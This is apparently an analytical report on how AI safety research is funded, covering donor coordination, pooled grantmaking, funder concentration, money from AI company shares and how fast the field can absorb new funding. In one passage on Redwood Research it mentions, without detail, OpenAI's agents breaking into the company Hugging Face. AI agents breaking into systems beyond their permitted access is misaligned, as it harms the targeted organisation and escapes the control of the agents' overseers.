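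In August 2026 that website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. AI Forge has since opened a second call for proposals, so its output may soon improve. The awards last one year, which is long enough to build a tool, but someone else must then maintain it. National security agencies also help choose the projects, and only American citizens and permanent residents may lead them, which limits what the programme can do for researchers elsewhere.

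Nvidia's pledge is too recent to have produced research. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $50 million a year would keep about 2,300 chips running continuously. That could pay for many expensive test runs, though not for task writers or human baselines. Donating an hour of chip time costs a chip maker less than renting that hour would cost a university. Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose systems the researchers will study, so someone independent should decide who gets the computing time.

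None of the five arrangements guarantees access to private models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks to examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up to AI, but that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

### One common test or several?

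Paying for one excellent test suite would avoid duplication and make results easy to compare, but everyone who relied on it would share its mistakes. METR discovered one such mistake in early 2026, and correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that several well-known forecasts of rapid AI progress draw on METR's data. Readers who think those forecasts confirm one another may be counting the same evidence more than once.

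Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people it timed was too small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most real work. Testing more models on the same tidy tasks would not solve this. Naam contrasts METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI seems to handle much shorter pieces of work, but that comparison depends on what the companies choose to release.

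The benefit of several tests depends on how similar their errors are. If k tests each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two tests' errors is r, the typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

If each test has a typical error (s) of 40%, the average of four tests with unrelated errors has a typical error of 20%. That rises to 32% if the correlation between the tests' errors (r) is 0.5, and to 40% if the tests all make the same mistake.

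Developers also train towards popular tests. Even without cheating, a company can train its model on similar problems until the model is better at the test than at the work the test represents. CASP, the protein contest, limited this by using new proteins in every round, but writing new 16-hour tasks for every generation of AI models would be expensive.

A third worry is that one accepted standard will drive out its rivals, because funders see less need for a second measure and researchers prefer to report scores that readers recognise. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown that METR's success has led a rival to lose funding. METR has made its measure easier to challenge by publishing its analysis code and data. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks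 that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI. A rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

Funders can get many of the savings of a common standard by sharing software and letting different groups write the tests. METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect offers some evidence that common software introduces only modest errors. When METR ran five models on its original tasks with both programs, the estimated horizons differed by 5% to 35%. Only two models had significantly different scores, though, so chance may explain much of the gap. On the enlarged suite, three models had almost the same horizons with either program. Changing the tasks seems to have mattered more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% from METR's old estimate to its new one, and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by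 57%, though these changes also reflect some random variation.

Dividing the work among several teams would not cost much more. In the estimate above, the cost rises with the number of tasks, so four teams writing 25 long tasks each would pay about as much for design and baselines as one team writing 100. They would need more managers, and each team's result would be less precise, but an error in one team's choice of tasks would affect only a quarter of the evidence. A funder could require all four teams to use Inspect and publish their scores, but keep their tasks private from AI developers and one another.

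## What goes wrong when funders are many, and when one dominates?

Having several funders protects a field from any one funder's mistakes. But they may pay for the same work or each wait for another to fill a gap, and one may support a harmful project that most of them would have refused. A single dominant funder avoids many of these problems but leaves researchers dependent on its judgement and finances.

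### Duplicated grants and neglected problems

Suppose ten funders each choose one of ten equally important problems without knowing what the others have chosen. If they choose at random, the expected number of problems that nobody funds is

10 × (1 − 1/10)^10 = 3.5

Some of the other problems would have two or three funders, which can be useful if their teams try different approaches. But more than a third of the problems would get nothing, even though the funders had enough money for all ten.

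Real funders can reduce the gaps by reading one another's grant lists, but these lists are often published late. Manifund notes that Schmidt Sciences closed a call for interpretability research in May 2026 and planned to make decisions that summer, but had announced no awards by 1 November. A funder planning its own interpretability programme that autumn could not have checked those awards for overlap. Funders also tend to favour well-known problems and people, which would leave more gaps than choosing at random.

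### The giver's dilemma

Sharing plans does not help if it encourages other donors to hold back. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two hypothetical donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will fill it, they can give their own money to something else. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give.

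Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1 million, enough for either to fill the funding gap at their shared first-choice charity. Both value filling it at 10. Each values a $1 million gift to their own second-choice charity at 8, but a gift to the other's second choice at only 2. If Alice fills the gap and Bob funds his second choice, Alice gets 12 and Bob gets 18. If each waits too long for the other to fill the gap and both fund their second choices, each gets only 10.

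GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, thinks Alice and Bob should be honest and split the cost. If half the money does half as much good, each then gets 15. The total is the same as when Alice pays alone, but neither donor loses by being open. Announcing a contribution first can be a disadvantage here because one funder's contribution makes the other's unnecessary, whereas in the earlier game with the interpretability tool and the dataset, it made the other's more valuable.

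GiveWell faced this problem in 2014 when it advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures expected to give slightly more than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined. If it had waited until the end of the year and topped up every charity to its target, a person who gave $1,000 to one charity would have caused Good Ventures to give that charity $1,000 less. Good Ventures therefore announced its grants before most individuals gave.

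In a harder case, a donor told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million, while the donor preferred a limit of $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million, much as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept the plan secret, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between those two amounts, at $6.8 million, so that donors would not regret sharing their plans.

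*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that splitting can fail over several years. Suppose a charity has a $1 million gap and a large donor fills half of what remains each year. If a small donor adds $100,000 in the first year, the large donor gives $50,000 less in the second year, $25,000 less in the third and $12,500 less in the fourth, offsetting $87,500 of the small gift. Real funding gaps change from year to year, so the effect would be less regular.

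*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that a large donor who holds back part of a charity's funding treats smaller donors as opponents before they have done anything to deserve it. The charity may also need the whole amount now.

AI safety funders sometimes make their gifts conditional instead. SFF recommended about $9.7 million of its $34.3 million in 2025 as matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Tallinn's $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons likewise depended on $10 million from others. Such a pledge gives other donors a reason to stop waiting, as long as they believe the pledged money will not arrive without them.

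### The unilateralist's curse

The giver's dilemma leaves good projects with too little money, but independent funders can also end up funding harmful projects. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people who want to do good can each take an action alone, and each estimates its value with some error. The action goes ahead if the most optimistic of them thinks it is worthwhile, so a harmful action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it.

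An AI safety project might be harmful if it published dangerous details from a test of biological knowledge, or discovered a technique that mainly made AI systems more capable. Suppose such a project has a true value of −1, and each of nine funders makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one funder has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the project is good. The chance that at least one of the nine does so is

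1 − 0.84^9 = 79%

The table compares several decision rules. It also shows how each would treat a good project with a value of +1.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any of nine can fund it | 79% | Almost 100% |
| Any of nine can fund it, but only if its estimate exceeds 1.07 | 16% | 99.7% |
| A majority of nine must approve | 0.7% | 99.3% |
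| All nine must approve | Almost 0% | 21% |

The third rule shows that the curse is not necessarily a reason to have fewer funders. If each of the nine demands stronger evidence because they know the others are also looking, they fund the harmful project no more often than a single funder would and almost never miss the good one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend adjustments of this kind, including deferring to the group's judgement. Giving every funder a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic funder then decides.

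These figures assume that the funders make unrelated errors and are equally well informed. If they all rely on the same mistaken report, a majority vote offers little protection. A majority may also reject a good idea that only one funder has the expertise to understand.

For most AI safety projects, the worst likely result is wasted money, so it helps that one optimistic funder can back a project alone, for the reasons Nelson gave for running projects in parallel. Joint decisions among funders are more useful for the few projects that could do serious damage.

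### What applicants spend

Applying to many funders takes time that researchers could spend on research. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new scheme run under Manifund, closed a $1 million round. It received 581 applications and funded 33 projects, with an average grant of about $30,000.

If each application took one day and a day's work cost $500, the applicants' time cost $290,500, equal to 29% of the money awarded. The 548 unsuccessful applicants would account for almost all of that. The figure would be 7% if each application took two hours and 87% if it took three days.

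The cost of applying, as a share of the money awarded, depends as much on the size of the grants as on the number of applicants. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for £27 million in grants. Even if each application took ten days of work at £400 a day, the total would be about £3.2 million, or 12% of the awards. Funders that make small grants can keep this cost down by asking applicants for less information. BlueDot's form for grants of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and applicants wait five days on average for a decision.

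Competition can encourage applicants to spend more than the funder needs them to. In a simple economic model, n identical applicants compete for one prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Each applicant then does best by spending

V × (n − 1) / n²

With ten applicants and a prize worth $30,000, each applicant spends $2,700, for a total of $27,000, or 90% of the prize. The waste in most grant rounds is lower than in the model, because a researcher values a $30,000 grant that must be spent on research less than $30,000 in cash.

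In 2019, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom used a more realistic contest model, in which researchers with ideas of differing quality compete by improving their proposals and the funder supports the highest-ranked ones. They found that the effort lost on proposals could be comparable to the scientific value of the funded research, especially when the funder can support only a few proposals. The loss grows when researchers also want grants for prestige or promotion.

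One remedy they suggest is a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, then draw the winners at random from the rest, so applicants gain nothing by perfecting a proposal that is already good enough. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 applications, so a lottery for 33 grants would have given each a 36% chance. The funder would have lost any information about which of the 91 were best, but studies of peer review suggest that reviewers have trouble making such distinctions anyway.

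Writing an application can also be useful in itself, since it may reveal a flaw in the plan. The time spent writing is better used if several funders can read the same application, which some pooled funds now allow.

### Pooling evaluators' judgements

SFF tries to combine several evaluators' opinions without forcing them to agree. Its method, the S-process, works roughly as follows, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its other accounts:

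1. For each application, every evaluator enters a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be at different levels of funding.
2. The funder enters similar curves for how valuable it would be to let each evaluator direct the next dollar.
3. A program lets the evaluators take turns allocating money to whatever they value most, given what the group has already allocated.
4. The evaluators discuss their disagreements, revise their curves and run the program again.
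5. The funder makes final adjustments.

Taking turns can produce different results from averaging. Suppose two evaluators have $200,000 to give out in grants of $100,000, and a second grant to the same group would add very little. The table shows how much each evaluator values a first grant to each of three groups.

| Group | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
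| Y | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Z | 0 | 8 | 4 |

If the evaluators average their scores, they fund projects X and Y. If they take turns, evaluator A funds X and evaluator B funds Z, even though A considers Z worthless. Turn-taking therefore helps unusual projects that have one strong supporter.

SFF's 2025 results include possible examples of both effects. SFF recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of extinction from AI, and 97% of this came from one track with three evaluators. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, received about three-quarters of its $919,000 from a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's curves. These figures measure disagreement only roughly, because evaluators may give less to a group once others have filled most of its funding gap.

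Letting each participant direct their own share of the money also exposes the S-process to the unilateralist's curse. A participant who thinks a project is harmful can argue against it but cannot stop another participant from funding it. Someone else has to decide when an objection is serious enough to block a grant.

Lightcone Commons applies a similar method to several funders at once. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, written by an evaluator who has taken part in four SFF rounds, explains that the funders also take turns, so those who like the same project share its cost. This is roughly what GiveWell recommended for Alice and Bob. A funder could hide its interest in a project so that others pay for it, but the evaluator thinks this would be obvious. It seems easier to notice among donors who know one another than among strangers.

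Applicants to Lightcone Commons have to answer only four questions. The platform also imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so researchers don't have to rewrite them. Evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about, and some invited grantors can pay urgent grants immediately and recover the money from the next round.

The platform charges 3% on top of the grants, and the evaluators receive another 2%. At the full rates, fees on $45 million in grants would be $2.25 million, although large funders pay less. The evaluators' fee rises with the amount of money they direct rather than with the results, so funders still have to judge whose advice is good.

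The two pooled funds are only partly independent. Tallinn and Moskovitz give to both, and at least two of SFF's 2025 evaluators, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, have also agreed to evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. An applicant who fails to persuade these evaluators at one fund may meet the same doubts at the other.

### SFF's 2026 round

SFF had plenty of money for its main 2026 round but struggled to evaluate applications and handle objections. Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF announced its recommendations more than five months later, on 30 September. It recommended about $63 million across 115 grants, compared with its estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

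*Introducing Lightcone Commons* reports that its author, an SFF evaluator, had more than 200 applications to deal with, even after screening. SFF expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on the round, or nine minutes per application if they read them all and did nothing else. The author spent longer than expected and still felt short of time.

Another evaluator, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, described the process as slow and unpleasant for both applicants and evaluators, but guessed that the final decisions achieved more than half the value that a better system could have produced with the same budget. Even if that guess is right, a $63 million round could still lose many millions of dollars in value.

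Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the S-process, refuses to facilitate a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked a panel of nine organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC mistakenly told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, when it could only advise. SFC attributed the mistake to internal confusion, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility.

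In a September update quoted by Manifund, Ashkie acknowledged that the round's process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC also did not facilitate some of the grants evaluators had recommended.

SFC needed a safeguard, because turn-taking alone would let one enthusiastic evaluator fund a harmful project. But the evaluators needed to know the rules in advance. A panel of nine in which any member could veto a project would have been far stricter than one that decided by majority, as the earlier example shows, and a purely advisory panel would have left the decision with SFC.

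The panel's members know the field well, but they may compete for money with the groups they review. SFC invited organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding. Three of the four that agreed to be named, including FAR AI, received recommendations from SFF in 2025. SFC does not reveal individual opinions outside its staff and funders, which helps reviewers speak freely but makes it harder for others to detect bias.

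### Coefficient Giving's share

Most of the money from funders outside the AI companies and governments still comes from Coefficient Giving. Across all the funders in Manifund's table, Coefficient accounted for about 72% of giving in 2025 and should account for 54% in 2026. These shares depend on the table's accuracy, and using Coefficient's own figure for 2025 would lower its share that year to 69%.

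Economists often measure concentration by squaring each organisation's share and adding the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized organisations that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, AI safety had the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and should have 3.0 in 2026. The table's 13 rows make the field look much more diverse than it is.

Funders don't always decide where their money goes. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, nearly as much as Tallinn, but SFF's evaluators help decide how to allocate it. Some of his giving therefore relies on judgements independent of Coefficient's. But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient staff, says that Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. If those funders follow its advice closely, their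 arrival will diversify the sources of money but not the decisions about how to spend it.

### One funder's errors and tastes

A dominant funder's mistake can leave a whole line of research without support. In the earlier example, a single funder wrongly rejected a good project 16% of the time, but two independent funders would both reject it only 2.5% of the time. The second funder helps much less if it waits for the first one's approval or uses the same advisers.

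By early 2025, Good Ventures had withdrawn from several areas, including work on the possible consciousness of digital minds and some organisations linked to the rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning and AI risk. It may have been right in each case, but Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, estimated at the time that many AI safety organisations received around 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures stopped funding one of these organisations, the other donors would have to give about five times as much to keep its budget unchanged.

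Coefficient has encouraged other donors to form independent views. It estimated that the opportunities it recommended to outside donors were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures was poorly placed to fund them. Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors, so the estimate needs outside checking, but it suggests that good projects can go unfunded even when a funder has a large budget.

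Researchers may also change their plans to suit the main funder. Suppose a researcher thinks project A is worth 10 and project B is worth 6, but expects the funder to have a 20% chance of accepting A and a 50% chance of accepting B. Applying for B has an expected value of 3, compared with 2 for A, so the researcher applies for B. The funder never sees A and may conclude that nobody wants to work on it. If another funder had a 50% chance of accepting A, the researcher could apply there instead.

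Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in AI safety. Funders can make it more likely by publishing lists of the work they want, although the lists also help new founders find neglected problems. Project Tailwind includes such a list, so Coefficient would learn more from the applications if it also encouraged ideas that are not on the list.

### The FTX Future Fund

A large funder can also disappear. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund, which aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. AI safety was one of its main focus areas. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received the money they expected. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that some grants already paid were recovered as a result of the bankruptcy.

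The damage could outlast the missing payments because people had already left other jobs to start AI safety work. Suppose a field's funding doubles and the number of people relying on it grows by 60%. If funding then returns to its original level, funding per person will be 38% lower than before the boom. Some groups that predate the new funder may also lose support because they now compete with the newcomers.

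FTX's collapse is also evidence for having several funders, because FTX was not the dominant one and Coefficient invited applications from affected grantees. If Coefficient had collapsed instead, no other funder could have replaced most of its grants.

Organisations can protect themselves by asking for money in advance, keeping reserves and hiring more slowly than a new donor's money would allow. Multi-year promises protect them less than they seem to, since a bankrupt funder cannot pay for the second year. But money in reserve does not speed up research today, and the FTX grants show that even money in the bank can be at risk if it came from fraud.

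### Money from AI company shares

The next large source of donations may be shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer calculated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of it. Giving away 5% of that sum each year would come to about $1.9 billion, slightly more than Manifund's larger AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

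The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders may give much of the money to other causes. The value of the pledges also depends on Anthropic's share price. The founders have promised the equivalent of about a tenth of the company, so each $100 billion change in its valuation changes the value of the pledges by about $10 billion.

In early 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. A stock market listing would make larger sales easier, although insiders usually have to wait several months after it to sell. As of September 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had completed its planned listing. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies went public. That forecast covers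 all causes, so it doesn't show how much AI safety research would receive.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so the example fits imperfectly, but the concern is reasonable for future donations. A serious AI accident could lower share prices and safety budgets just when the field needed more research. The lost funding would matter less if valuations fell because AI progress had stalled.

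Grantees should be less likely to have to return the Anthropic money than FTX's. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and has written about the expected donations, told Transformer that a collapse in AI share prices would not lead anyone to reclaim gifts made from legitimately earned shares. Grantees could still lose future payments.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. A donor who owns Anthropic shares may prefer research that makes its products safer without delaying them, and may be reluctant to support campaigns to stop AI development. The donor might sincerely believe that this research is better, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the choice reflected judgement or self-interest. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group, which campaigns to pause AI development, because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

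Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviews. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donors who can give more when the share price rises.

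One response is to refuse the money, as the Astralis Foundation does with donations from major AI companies and their employees. This protects its independence but gives up what may become the largest source of new funding. Donors could instead pay into a fund, preferably several years in advance, and leave the choice of grants to managers who own no AI shares.

According to Manifund, Coefficient and Good Ventures by default donate their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial stake in businesses that their AI policy grants might affect. The charity has reported that Coefficient expects the donated investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

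This removes the most direct conflict. But Coefficient also cares about malaria, which brings back a version of the giver's dilemma. If the shares replace cash that Coefficient would otherwise have given to the charity, a higher share price still frees up money for Coefficient's other work. The separation would be more complete if Coefficient set its usual support for the charity without counting the shares. The policy also does not cover shares owned by outside donors who take Coefficient's advice.

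### What one informed funder can do

A dominant funder can avoid the giver's dilemma more easily because it knows that nobody else is likely to pay. It can also compare hundreds of projects, notice what work is missing and recruit someone to do it. Small funders might each see the same gap but lack the money or staff to fill it.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, argues that looking for founders and designing new projects is a large part of the job. Grantmakers at Coefficient, where he works, do this as well as reviewing applications. He credits funders like Coefficient with a strong record of starting useful groups and careers that would not otherwise have existed. As an insider, he is well placed to know how the grants came about but not to judge them independently. Some of the founders might have found other backers if Coefficient had said no.

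Speed is another advantage. Coefficient took six weeks to confirm its $160 million grant to Resolution, while SFF took more than five months to announce recommendations worth less than half as much, though SFF, unlike Coefficient, had to compare hundreds of applicants. Small funders can also be quick. Around 40 people working with SFF can each approve urgent "speculation grants" from budgets of $400,000 to $500,000, without waiting for a full round.

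Filling gaps takes more staff time per dollar than choosing among applications, according to Coefficient's staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient closed a request for proposals that it would have preferred to keep open so that its staff could concentrate on the gaps they had identified. As a result, researchers with ideas the staff had not considered lost one way to reach the field's largest funder.

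## How fast can the field absorb more money?

A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can spend in a given time without a steep fall in its marginal return. Staff time at Coefficient Giving is one limit on this capacity. Trained researchers may also be scarce, and scientists in other fields may not want to move into AI safety. American medical research is an example of a budget growing faster than the field it funds.

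### The doubling of the NIH budget

In 1998 a coalition in the US Congress wanted to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five, and annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion by 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) treats the episode as a warning to other sciences.

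Spending rose by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, but by only 66% after adjusting for the prices that medical researchers pay, because those prices rose faster.

A matching rise in output is hard to find. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at about the same rate as before. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the country's basic research budget, but their share of American scientific papers did not increase. Freeman and Van Reenen admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that counting papers ignores their quality. Most scientists in the field believed the money had sped up discovery. Still, the figures are consistent with the view that a more gradual increase would have achieved more.

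This is compatible with the finding by Azoulay and colleagues that extra NIH money led to more private patents, because the windfalls they studied were small additions to single research areas, where scientists with good proposals were already waiting for money. A doubling of funding across all of medicine would exhaust the supply of such proposals much sooner.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with a model that economists normally use for investment in machines:

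K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) · K(t − 1)

Here K is the number of researchers in a given year, I is the number of newcomers, and δ is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 researchers in five years, it must take in about 271 a year. Once it gets there, it needs only 100 a year, so it would have openings for little more than a third of the people universities had expanded to train. If the field took ten years to double, it would need about 175 newcomers a year, and the later drop to 100 would be much smaller.

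Fast growth is also more disruptive while it lasts. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of researchers added each year, adding 200 a year for five years causes twice as much total disruption as adding 100 a year for ten.

When the doubling ended, Congress kept the NIH's budget nearly flat, and by 2007 the budget had lost about 11% of its purchasing power. The table shows what happened to applications for the agency's standard research grant.

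| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Scientists applied more often as their chances fell, because a laboratory that lost its grant might have to close. Many also had to revise and resubmit. The share of successful first-time applicants who won with their original proposal fell from 49% in 2003 to 28% in 2007.

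Young researchers suffered most. Laboratories had used much of the new money to hire postdocs, who do research on temporary contracts after a doctorate. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20–30% of the larger group trained in the 2000s to do so.

*Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article by two economists in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests a partial remedy. Funders could add a little to each grant for universities to set aside to support researchers when budgets stop growing. AI safety funders could copy this cheaply. Adding 10% to a three-year grant would pay for nearly four more months of work at the same rate, which might be long enough to find another donor.

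### Higher pay for the same people

Extra money can also raise salaries instead of producing more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on pay, and that higher wages do little to change the number of scientists. Using American survey data, he found that government research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often worked on defence. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, there was no similar rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work.

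Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves could be 30–50% too high. With an error of that size, a budget estimated to have bought 100 extra units of research would have bought only 67 to 77. Private research may also shrink, because government spending raises researchers' wages even for companies that receive none of the money.

How much of a new budget turns into higher pay depends on how many more people become available when pay rises. If a 1% rise in pay increases their number by ε%, and a field multiplies its salary spending by g, then

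people grow by a factor of g^(ε/(1 + ε)), and pay grows by a factor of g^(1/(1 + ε))

The table shows what happens when salary spending doubles.

| ε | Extra people | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

Nobody seems to have estimated ε for AI safety. It is probably high for software engineers, since the field employs a tiny share of them and could attract more by paying well. It is probably low for people who have already supervised several alignment projects, because higher salaries can't quickly increase their number.

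But higher pay is not necessarily wasted. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for the best people. Resolution pays well above usual university and non-profit rates, but does not match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Such a salary gains the field a researcher if it persuades someone to leave a job improving AI capabilities, but if it attracts someone from another safety group, that group may simply have to raise its own pay.

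### The cost of changing subject

A field can also grow by persuading established scientists to switch to it. The best evidence on what this costs again comes from the NIH, which sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded to these offers by comparing each topic with their earlier publications and looking at who applied. Scientists preferred topics close to their past work, but more money could persuade some of them to apply for topics further away. Myers used these two effects to estimate how much money would make up for a given change of direction. He also had to account for competition, because larger prizes attract more rivals, and ignoring this would make scientists seem to care less about money than they did.

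Money had only a small effect on how far scientists moved from their earlier work. *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2023), a set of lecture slides, gives an elasticity of about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding moves a scientist only about 1% further. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, calculated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million before making a 30% change, a common size in his data. The NIH's usual grants were all smaller than that.

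Scientists' past work affected whether they applied far more than the size of the prize did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. A funder with a new topic will therefore mostly get applications from people who were already working on something similar.

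It is less clear how long the changes last. In 2019 Myers wrote that winners' new direction faded after four to five years, but his 2023 slides, which cover the published version of the research, describe the changes as persistent. In the published study, the scientists who applied for targeted grants also appeared to be more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

The $4 million is grant money, and a biomedical grant has to pay for staff, animals and equipment as well as the scientist. A mathematician who becomes interested in alignment may need only a salary and some computing power. AI safety may also appeal to scientists for reasons other than money, especially if they are worried about AI. The Alignment Project offered grants of at most £1 million (about $1.3 million) and attracted hundreds of applications, many from people new to the subject.

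Those applicants may have been the easiest to attract, though. A statistician who already studies neural networks can move into AI safety with a small change of topic, but later recruits may have to come from increasingly distant fields. Myers's results suggest that a funder would then do better to pay for researchers to change fields, for instance by funding a year of study and a mentor, than to offer ever larger research grants. He knew of no major science funder that offered grants for that purpose. Some AI safety funding has had that purpose, including the career programme that Coefficient recently transferred to BlueDot Impact.

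### How many AI safety researchers are there?

The most detailed count, from September 2025, found about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. A similar count in 2022 found about 300 technical staff.

The person who made the count used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many staff worked on safety. The technical list has 70 entries. It includes an estimated 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

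These numbers are rough. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It omits several Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. A member of one university centre said that his group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Some other entries may be too high, because not everyone at a listed organisation works on safety. The true total could easily be twice as large.

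The growth rate may be more reliable than the total if the omissions have stayed similar from year to year. A curve fitted to the data since 2010 shows technical staff growing 21% a year. At that rate, the workforce would take more than nine years to grow sixfold, while Coefficient's AI safety commitments grew that much in two.

A billion dollars would pay for 2,500 researchers for a year at $400,000 each, including computing and overheads. That is about four times the number in the count. Coefficient's grants last several years and cover more than technical research, so it does not need to find all those people in 2026. But to sustain this pace of spending, funders will need the workforce to grow much faster than it has.

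The field seems to have enough beginners. MATS, an AI safety mentoring programme, began with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time. It admits 4–7% of applicants, so it may turn away more than 1,300 people each round. Interviews with people who hire for AI safety organisations suggest that the field is short of experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers.

Money cannot remove this shortage quickly, as a simple example shows. Suppose a third of the experienced researchers each train two people at a time, and training takes two years. A group of 90 experienced researchers would grow to 150 in two years, or about 29% a year, even if nobody left. If two-thirds of them became mentors, the group would grow to 210, or about 53% a year, but far fewer experienced people would have time for their own research in the meantime.

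### The shortage of grantmakers

Money also has to pass through a grantmaker, a person who finds, investigates and recommends grants for a funder. A March 2026 estimate put the number of full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. It took 20 minutes to make, and its author had little confidence in it. Including senior managers, advisers and people in related jobs would raise the range to about 70 to 90.

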